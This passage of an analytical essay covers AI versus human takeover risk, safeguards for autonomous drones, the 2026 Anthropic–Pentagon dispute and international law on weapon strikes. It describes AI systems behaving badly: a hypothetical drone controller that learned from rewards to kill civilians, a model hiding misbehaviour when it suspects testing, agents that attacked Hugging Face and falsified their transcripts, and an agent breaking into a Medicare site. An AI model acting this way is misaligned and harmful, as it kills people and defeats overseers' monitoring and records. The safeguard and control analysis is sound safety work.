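With invented values of 0.1 for $m$, 0.2 for $h$ and 0.9 for $f$, this is about 0.26. Solving alignment completely would lower it only to 0.18, and perhaps not that far if obedient AI makes mass killing easier. So he has a good case that alignment alone wouldn't make most people safe. But his stronger claim, that alignment makes no difference to their chances, requires $hf$ to be close to 1, and he gives no evidence for a value that high.

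A year later, YonatanK (2025), in *\$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk*, offered money to readers who would take the problem seriously. Seth Herd agreed that the problem is neglected but thought the killers would probably rebuild a civilisation with many human values. He considered this a catastrophe and the end of "me and everyone I know", but probably not the end of humanity. Mitchell Porter thought today's powerful people would rather strip their rivals of advanced technology than exterminate them. He also expected that if humans ruled through superintelligent AI, the AI would end up making most of the decisions.

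Another reader, avturchin, remarked that for him personally such a risk is like ageing, which will also kill him and his friends, and that the only difference is the value of future generations. YonatanK objected that most people don't see being killed along with their families that way. Both descriptions can be accurate. Someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years has a reason to prefer a human tyrant who leaves some survivors, but that reason doesn't apply to a person who expects to be among the dead.

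### What would settle the comparison

Some decisions don't depend on whether a takeover by people or by an AI system would be worse. Davidson has argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would deserve more work because so few people study it. Safeguards that lower both risks are worth having whichever is worse. The comparison matters when a measure lowers one risk but raises the other, as making AI systems more obedient to their developer may. A measure that lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points but raises the chance of a human takeover by one point is worthwhile unless a human takeover is more than twice as bad.

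To estimate that ratio, researchers would need to know whether a model keeps its good values when its restraint fails. They could train small models to ignore human control, leave the rest of their training unchanged, and measure how much of their honesty and concern for people remains. That would give a rough value for the correlation in the earlier example. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with increasing amounts of training in automated environments, since Davidson and his critics both expect such training to make things worse.

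One reader in the LessWrong discussion asked whether there was any evidence that Claude would become cruel if someone tricked it into believing it already controlled the world. Such a test is feasible. A cruel response would be strong evidence against Davidson's view, but a kind one would be weaker evidence for it, because a capable model might suspect a test.

Historians could provide evidence about takeovers by people by comparing how rulers behaved before and after they became secure, though even the most secure rulers still depended on other people. The answer also depends on how to weigh people alive now against those who might live later, so two people could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a takeover by people or by an AI system is worse.

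## Threat modelling for autonomous weapons

Armed drones raise the question of whether it matters if people or an AI system caused the harm, though on a smaller scale than a coup. Defence ministries already have to answer it when they choose safeguards for the drones. People could misuse the drones or steal control of them, or the drones could attack the wrong target without anyone intending it.

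### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whatever it looks like and whether or not it uses AI. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. With a remotely piloted drone, a person in a control room can decide all three.

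The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, adds an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may find, track and rank targets and decide when to fire, but an operator must choose the particular target, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank. A drone sent to destroy six tanks at a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a given model within ten kilometres is autonomous.

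The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only targets an operator has selected. That is a reasonable way to classify lawful use, but a thief who takes over the drone doesn't share that intention, so a threat model should go by what the drone can do. Specialists also disagree about the vocabulary, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

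### Five causes of one attack

Suppose an army uses fifty armed drones to guard a road near a border. An AI system directs them, assigning each drone an area and deciding which vehicles to attack. One afternoon the drones destroy a convoy of twenty buses and lorries that is taking civilians out of a besieged town. There are five possible explanations:

- The army's commander knew who was in the convoy and ordered the attack.
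- A technician with a valid account added the convoy to the target list.
- An enemy group broke into the system and took over the drones.
- The drones mistook the convoy for a military supply column.
- The AI system knew that the vehicles were civilian. In training it had earned rewards for keeping roads open, and it had learned to remove slow traffic.

People intended the deaths in the first three cases and nobody did in the fourth. In the fifth, only the AI system chose to attack civilians. The table rates eight safeguards against each cause. The ratings are rough judgements and assume each safeguard is well built.

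| Safeguard | Commander orders it | Insider diverts the drones | Outsider takes over | Drones misidentify the convoy | AI system chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and number of strikes | Fails if he sets them | Works | Works | Works by limiting deaths | Works |
| Separate human authorisation to fire | Fails | Works unless the insider gives it | Works if he can't forge it | Works partly | Works if the human sees the real images |
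| Recall | Fails | Works if someone else holds the switch | Fails, and may make things worse | Works if someone notices in time | Works if it bypasses the AI system |
| Tamper-proof records | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards | Help afterwards |
| Vetting of staff | May make things worse | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Deterrence | Works partly | Works partly | Works partly | Fails | Mostly fails |
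| AI system aligned with its owner | Makes things worse | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| AI system that refuses unlawful orders | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails | May make things worse |

### Limits built into the weapon

Limits on area, time and number of strikes help against four of the five causes. Suppose the drones can fire only inside a marked zone and only for thirty minutes after launch, and the whole group must return to base after three strikes for a person to reset the count by hand. The convoy is then safe outside the zone, and inside it the drones can destroy at most three of the twenty vehicles, whether the order came from a technician, an enemy or the AI system. These limits work even if nobody knows the cause, and they are the kind of safeguard Ngo had in mind.

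The limit on strikes is especially useful against mistakes that many drones make together. Suppose each of fifty drones has a 1% chance of mistaking the convoy for a military column. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more drones attacking would be less than one in ten billion. But the drones all run the same software and see the same vehicles, so they may all be wrong at once, and the chance that the whole group attacks could be close to 1%. The average number of drones attacking each convoy is 0.5 in both cases, but a massacre is much more likely in the second.

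A commander who sets the drones' limits himself can widen them before committing a crime. The limits restrain him only if someone else sets them, such as the ministry or the country that supplied the drones, and he can't easily remove them. They also make the drones less useful in battle, because a real enemy column would lose three vehicles and keep advancing. Armies therefore have a reason to set the limits loosely.

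### Authorisation and recall

If a person has to approve each strike, the AI system can't attack the convoy on its own. It could still mislead the approving officer by labelling the buses as military lorries, so the safeguard depends on what the officer sees. The same applies to accidental errors. Suppose the software mislabels one civilian convoy in 200. An officer who studies the drones' own video and catches nine in ten of these mistakes would approve an attack on one convoy in 2,000. An officer who sees only the software's label and catches one in ten would approve an attack on about one in 220.

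Requiring authorisation offers little protection against a commander, who can give it himself or pick an officer who will. It does add one more person who might refuse.

Approving a strike is also different from supervising one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Humans start actions today, but the revision anticipates systems in which AI starts them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

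Authorisation and monitoring differ most when the human does nothing, perhaps because an enemy has jammed the radio link. The drones then hold their fire if they need authorisation, but attack if they are only being monitored. Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of drones grows. If fifty drones each propose a target in the same minute, a lone supervisor has an average of 1.2 seconds to object to each one.

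A recall signal doesn't protect against an attacker who controls it, as the commander does. An outsider who has taken over the drones can make them ignore the signal, and one who learns to imitate it could ground the drones just when the army needs them. If the threat is a misaligned AI system, the signal has to reach the drones directly, because the system might not relay it. Engineers could instead make the drones land unless they keep receiving permission to fly. That removes the need for a recall signal to get through, but it lets anyone with a jammer bring the drones down.

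### Records, staff and threats

Investigators can use records to determine which of the five things happened, though too late to save the first convoy. The cause matters because the next steps are so different. A criminal order calls for an arrest, a misidentification for better training data, and a hidden goal for grounding every unit that runs the same AI system. The records need to include orders, logins, software versions and images. The AI system must not be able to alter them, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified actions in their own transcripts.

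Vetting is mainly a defence against the technician. The commander can misuse it to replace officers who might refuse a criminal order with people loyal to him. Deterrence works best on people who have something to lose and expect investigators to find them, so it also depends on good records. Threats can't correct a camera's errors, though the prospect of damages may persuade its owner to test it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI system that expects to be deleted anyway has little to lose.

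### A weapon that refuses orders

An AI system aligned with its owner would not attack a convoy for reasons of its own, but if a commander ordered the attack, it would carry it out efficiently and without hesitation, whereas a human pilot might refuse. Training the AI system to refuse clearly unlawful orders is one way to restore that check.

A system that can refuse unlawful orders needs some discretion to decide what is lawful, and a misaligned system could abuse it. For example, it might refuse to defend a town and claim that the defence was illegal. Designers could reduce the danger by giving the system only a veto. It could decline to strike a convoy but couldn't choose another target, and it would have to report each refusal to someone outside the commander's unit. A misaligned system then couldn't use its discretion to start an attack, but it could still leave civilians undefended.

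Even a system designed to refuse only criminal orders would sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is criminal, and the system refuses 90% of criminal orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse nine of the ten criminal orders and about 100 lawful ones, or roughly 11 lawful orders for every crime prevented. These wrongful refusals would be worth accepting if each caused only a short delay while a second officer checked the order, but not if soldiers died during the delay.

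The Pentagon's stated position leaves little room for this kind of safeguard. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to court-martial, but it doesn't follow that the software should carry out every order.

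### Hijacked robots

Most of the robots that an attacker could turn into weapons belong to civilians. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an enemy might one day be able to take over millions of robots, vehicles and drones with a single software update. In their worst case, hijacked machines attack the fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, endangering about a million people and disrupting a third of US container shipping capacity.

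Vermeer and colleagues, like Ngo, care more about what an attacker can do than about whether it is human. Their threat table sorts attackers into individuals, organised groups and states. An individual might cause a mass-casualty event, while groups and states might cause a catastrophe. Misaligned AGI isn't in the table, but they mention it in the text alongside highly capable states as a possible source of the largest attacks.

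They suggest several rules that would apply to any robot:

- A robot would accept new software only while it is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- It would carry a receiver for keep-away signals, which sensitive sites could broadcast.
- If it malfunctioned, it would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to await repair.
- Its onboard controller would use narrow software made for the job instead of AGI, and no AGI could write or download a controller without a human's direct authorisation.

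The rule on updates would keep both an outsider and the directing AI system from rewriting the fifty drones' controllers in flight. A keep-away transmitter travelling with the convoy might protect it even if someone had already changed the target list. The paper also recommends giving each robot only the functions its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid.

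These rules do little to stop the commander, who could have the receivers removed. The paper leaves out robots that a hostile state builds and deploys in war. Vermeer and colleagues also admit that rogue manufacturers would ignore a ban and that some honest ones would find ways around it. They see few "no regrets" restrictions, if any, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. The players in RAND's crisis exercise were more optimistic and listed several no-regret measures, though they were dealing with an emergency rather than regulating an industry.

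Before the latest round of treaty talks, the UN human rights office warned that non-state armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit them, Anews reports. A militia that owns fifty drones has no ministry to set its limits and no independent officer to approve its strikes. Any protection would have to come from manufacturer safeguards that the militia couldn't easily remove, or from preventing the militia from getting the drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the United States would also lose exclusive control over such weapons once it exported them.

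### Directive 3000.09

The directive on how the US military should develop and use autonomous weapons already groups together several of the causes in the convoy example. It defines a failure as any loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed, and lists causes including human error, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and decoys. Designers have to reduce the chance and the consequences of failure, whatever the cause. Young and Leveson recommended much the same approach.

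The directive handles the commander's crime separately, by requiring everyone who authorises or operates the weapons to follow the law of war. Its rules on failures are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If the commander intended to kill the people in the convoy, the drones performed as he wished. A hidden goal in the AI system would count as a failure under the general definition, though it isn't among the listed causes. The closest the directive comes to mentioning one is its requirement to test for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

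The directive includes several of the safeguards in the table. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. It must also have protection against tampering, technology that staff can audit, and clear procedures for switching functions off. The directive sets no general maximum number of strikes.

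The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human to approve each attack. It requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. Human Rights Watch criticises this phrase as ambiguous. The Washington research group CNAS (2023) notes that the department kept the phrase unchanged from the 2012 version and that it is central to the US position at the United Nations.

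Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that attack objects under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The cause matters because a requirement that helps with some causes may make others worse. Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After a first mistaken attack, that could prevent another. But a weapon that can be reprogrammed quickly is also more useful to an insider or an intruder, which is why Vermeer and colleagues want updates made only over a wired connection.

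### Pressure to move faster

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally expels American forces. This danger combines two of the five causes. In the convoy example, the enemy could do this just by making the buses look like military lorries, without taking over the drones. Cybersecurity wouldn't prevent this, but a limit on strikes would still reduce the deaths.

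A US Senate committee has approved a bill that would specify what human judgement requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

People don't always follow written rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten officials described requirements that didn't match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.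 Some of the projects were at an early stage and the guidelines aren't binding, but the office that teaches people about them had filled only three of its ten posts.

Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Two months later the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

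### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over who should set the limits on military AI. The Department of Defense, which had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed, with exceptions for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

In late February, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it didn't give way, he might invoke a law to designate it essential to national security, or might instead declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. The law firm Wiley describes the meeting in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On 3 March he decided that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

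The government mainly argues that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, made this argument in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes, so it was objecting to the restriction and not defending a planned weapon. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

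Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company claimed in court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing and could do the same to any federal contractor with unwelcome views.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that there were two court cases because the department had relied on two statutes. A judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March. PBS (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington declined in April to block the other while it considered the case. The appeals court's judges later seemed critical of the government at a hearing, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*.

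On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling is about how the government treated a critic and doesn't settle who should decide what a weapon may do.

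In the convoy example, Anthropic's restriction would keep Claude from choosing the targets, so neither a mistake by Claude nor a hidden goal in Claude could lead to the civilians' deaths. The restriction would not stop a commander who uses piloted drones or another company's model.

The government's worry is stronger when a supplier can switch a weapon off. A remote switch at a company's headquarters might stop a criminal commander, but it would also let a spy inside the company disable an army. To address this, the June memorandum requires that no company be able to prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. This requirement is a drawback when the danger is a misaligned system. OpenAI could shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face because it controlled them, but a supplier that discovered a hidden goal in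 a weapon's software might have to persuade the government to act while the drones were still flying.

A contract can limit how an autonomous weapon is used without giving the supplier the power to disable it. A ministry could keep sole power to disable the weapon and still require its supplier to report serious defects within hours.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If so, future limits on military AI will have to come mostly from Congress and the Pentagon.

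### Tests that would rank the causes

A ministry with money for only two or three of the safeguards needs to know which of the five causes is most dangerous. It could find out part of the answer on a test range, with unarmed drones and empty vehicles. (The June memorandum asks for a plan that includes an AI test range.)

Separate teams would play the commander, the technician and the intruder. Another team would disguise the convoy, and engineers would train a copy of the AI system to pursue a hidden goal. The organisers would give each team the same amount of time and record how many vehicles it "destroyed".

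Engineers can switch four of the safeguards on and off: the built-in limits, authorisation, recall and refusal of unlawful orders. Testing each of the 16 combinations against all five causes gives 80 cases. Engineers could simulate all 80 and check the most surprising results on the range. If recall hardly helped in any of them, for instance, the ministry could spend the money on stricter limits.

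The drones' records need a different test, in which investigators would receive only the records from a staged attack and have to say which of the five causes was behind it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the investigators did little better, the army would need better records before relying on them to decide whether to arrest someone or ground its drones.

In the expected-loss formula, these tests estimate how often attempts succeed and how much damage they do, but not how often attempts occur. Ministries can use military history to estimate how often commanders and technicians commit crimes. For misidentification, they can count mistakes and near misses in exercises and in the field, provided that somebody monitors the weapons after deployment. They have hardly any comparable record for misaligned AI systems that direct weapons.

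If the AI system completes 300 missions without attacking civilians, the ministry can be 95% confident only that such attacks would occur in fewer than about 1% of missions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the ministry would need about 30,000 missions without an attack on civilians, and it might have to start again after any significant change to the software. A misaligned system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Limits that the system can't change therefore protect better against a hidden goal than a clean test record does.

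## The law on autonomous weapons and on state responsibility

If the convoy that the fifty drones destroyed had been just across the border, and the dead had been another country's citizens, their government could have demanded compensation from the state that launched the drones, asked for its commander to stand trial, or fought back. Different rules apply to each response, and whether a person chose the target matters much more for the trial than for the compensation.

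### When a state answers for its weapons

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. They aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state is responsible for an act that breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the act legally counts as the state's own. Finding out who carried out the act is a separate matter.

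Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, including its army, count as acts of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. In 1914, for example, two Mexican army officers demanded money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he didn't pay. Nobody had authorised this, but in 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their military position to do it.

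Under Article 8, the acts of people outside the government count as the state's if they follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has set a strict test for control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this support wasn't enough to make the rebels' abuses count as American acts. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

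Article 7 doesn't fit a drone that exceeds its orders, because a drone isn't an organ. An organ is a person or entity that has this status, usually under the state's own law, and armies treat drones as equipment. It is simpler to say that the soldiers' launch of the drones was an act of the state and that the deaths resulted from it. Article 7 is still useful as a comparison. Mexico couldn't escape responsibility by showing that its officers had disobeyed orders, so a state could hardly escape it by showing that its software hadn't worked as ordered.

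So the strike is attributable to the state whether the commander ordered it, a technician diverted the drones while on duty, or the AI system chose the convoy itself. It probably isn't attributable if an enemy group hijacked the drones, although the state may be responsible for guarding them badly. If a private contractor flies them, the victims may have to prove state control under Article 8.

### A strike can be the state's act without being a breach

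The victims' government also has to show that the strike broke a rule. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent or carelessness, because each obligation has its own standard. In war, an army must not direct attacks at civilians, and it must do everything feasible to check that its targets are military. Many lawyers conclude that an honest and reasonable mistake isn't a violation. If the army had tested its drones thoroughly and they still misidentified the buses as military lorries, the deaths might be attributable to the state but not unlawful.

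The hidden-goal case is harder. If the drones are equipment, nobody made the civilians the object of an attack, so a court would look at how carefully the army tested and supervised the system. If the AI system is more like a soldier, it attacked people it knew to be civilians, and the breach is obvious. The choice of description hardly affects whether the attack is attributed to the state, but it could decide whether the victims have a claim.

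A state might also plead *force majeure* under Article 23, which excuses it when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A state can't use this excuse if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that gives weapons to software whose behaviour it can't fully predict has arguably accepted that risk.

States sometimes pay compensation without settling who is legally responsible. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay \$61.8 million to the families but didn't admit legal liability. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues for a firmer basis for such payments, under which states would be liable for serious violations of the law of war even when no individual has committed a crime.

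### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individual people, so neither the state nor the drones could be defendants. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule sets a different standard. They must have meant to do what they did, and they must have either meant to cause the result or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

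The obvious charge for the convoy strike is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The commander who ordered the strike is guilty of this, and so is the technician if he knew who was in the vehicles. If the drones misidentified the convoy or the AI system chose it for its own reasons, no person had the required intent.

In the *Bemba* case, ICC judges ruled in 2009 that a defendant must have been virtually certain the harm would occur, which excludes someone who only accepted a risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in *Galić* (2003), where it held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who launches drones he knows to be unreliable might therefore be convicted under the *Galić* standard but not under the *Bemba* standard.

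The ICC's standard looks odd when a weapon is used repeatedly. Suppose a commander knows that his drones have a 1% chance of attacking civilians on each mission, and he sends them on 300 missions. The chance of at least one such attack is about 95%. He can be nearly certain that the drones will attack civilians during the campaign, but before each mission he can be 99% confident that they won't. Prosecutors normally have to prove intent for the specific attack charged, so he would probably not be convicted.

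Command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Statute, lowers the standard for commanders in some cases. A military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A commander who ignored signs that the technician was tampering with target lists could be guilty without having wanted anyone dead. But someone under his command must have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one, so command responsibility doesn't close the responsibility gap when the AI system acts alone.

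Suppose that after the first massacre, investigators tell the commander that the system has learned to destroy slow civilian traffic, and he sends it back to the same crowded road. He is now aware that it will kill civilians in the ordinary course of events, so prosecutors could charge him directly under Article 30.

### Self-defence against a strike that nobody intended

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs". The ICJ held in the Nicaragua case that an operation's scale and effects distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. Destroying twenty buses and lorries full of people is probably large enough to qualify. The dispute is over whether someone must also have intended the destruction.

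The ICJ touched on intention in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In 1987 a missile hit a US-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf, and in 1988 a mine damaged a US warship. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The court ruled that the United States had to prove both that Iran was responsible and that the incidents were armed attacks, and that it had failed to do so.

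The judges said that the missile, fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that tanker, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. They also saw no proof that the mine that struck another tanker was laid with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels. A missile that hits whatever it finds is close to an autonomous weapon. If self-defence requires an attacker to have had a particular victim in mind, a state could release such weapons near its enemies and claim that it hadn't attacked any of them.

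The remarks were brief, and the court had other reasons for its decision, so they are a weak basis for requiring specific intention. The judges also left open whether the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, rejected any requirement of specific intention in *Self-Defense and the Oil Platforms Decision* (2004).

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its drafters disagreed about a similar case, in which a state's spying unexpectedly causes serious damage. Most thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, while some wouldn't call it one. The majority added that the victim would struggle to show that responding with force was necessary.

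Intention probably matters most when judging necessity. A state may use force to stop an attack or prevent the next one, but not as punishment. If the drones' owner admits the error and grounds them, the neighbour has no attack to stop or prevent. Deterrence, which made retaliation worthwhile in the earlier calculation, isn't a lawful reason by itself. If the drones keep coming, the neighbour can shoot them down, and may be entitled to strike their control station, even if their owner is horrified by what they are doing.

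In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed deep inside Pakistan without killing anyone. India blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry but didn't retaliate. It might have responded very differently if the missile had hit a town.

### A rogue AI with no state behind it

No attribution rule makes a state responsible for an AI system that acts without any government's direction. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare website was working for a private company. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the US government directed it, so the intrusion wasn't an act of the United States under Article 8.

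A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers and killed dozens of sailors. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and hadn't warned the ships. A government would be in a similar position if it learned that rogue agents were attacking a neighbour from a data centre on its territory and left them running. The claim against it would be much weaker if it didn't know about the agents, or if it promptly tried to stop them.

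The legal question is harder if a neighbouring state wants to destroy the data centre itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter doesn't specify who must carry out an armed attack. The United States and some other countries claim a right to strike armed groups abroad when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop them. Other governments reject this claim. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. Extending the already controversial "unwilling or unable" claim to a rogue AI would stretch it further, so a government would be much safer asking the host state for permission.

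Another possible justification is necessity under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, which is separate from the necessity requirement in self-defence. It can excuse an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if nobody has attacked. The Commission's commentary mentions the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off the English coast in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. But the wreck lay outside any other country's territory, and many lawyers doubt that necessity could excuse bombing a data centre in a country that objects. A state that helped to cause the danger can't rely on necessity either.

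### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. At the previous review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

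A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) then met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. It adopted these non-binding elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them the following week in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements are a description of the weapons, prohibitions and other rules based on the law of war, a requirement of control and human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and measures on accountability.

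The elements regulate both the weapon and its user, but their rules on the weapon are weaker. Their description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on what its designers built it for, as in den Bosch explained in a United Nations transcript. This suits threat modelling better than the Pentagon directive's test of what users intend. Like the directive, the description distinguishes an attack on one formation that a person has selected from an attack on a whole type of target.

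The duties, however, belong to people and governments. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), placed the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Several of those obligations still concerned the weapon itself. States were to limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time and that it couldn't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

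The text lost some of the provisions that dealt most directly with the weapons themselves in the last week. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation that some delegations found "shall" too much like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also omits references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among those insisting on changes. France later said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were among the subjects that needed more work.

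These omissions matter most for a misaligned system. It learns its hidden goal in training, before any commander uses it, so rules about how soldiers use the weapon may come too late.

### Why governments disagree about a treaty

The United States and Russia say that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. At the September session, the US delegate wanted experts to spend more time on how current rules apply and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. There is a military reason to want few restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut communications.

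Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. Russia accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how. Turkey's delegate similarly insisted that every "must" in the elements only restates duties that a state already has.

Supporters of a treaty want common rules before autonomous weapons become normal. Austria's delegate warned that countries would otherwise interpret the law in many different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaigning organisations, also cites the dangers of unlawful killings, biased software and weaker accountability.

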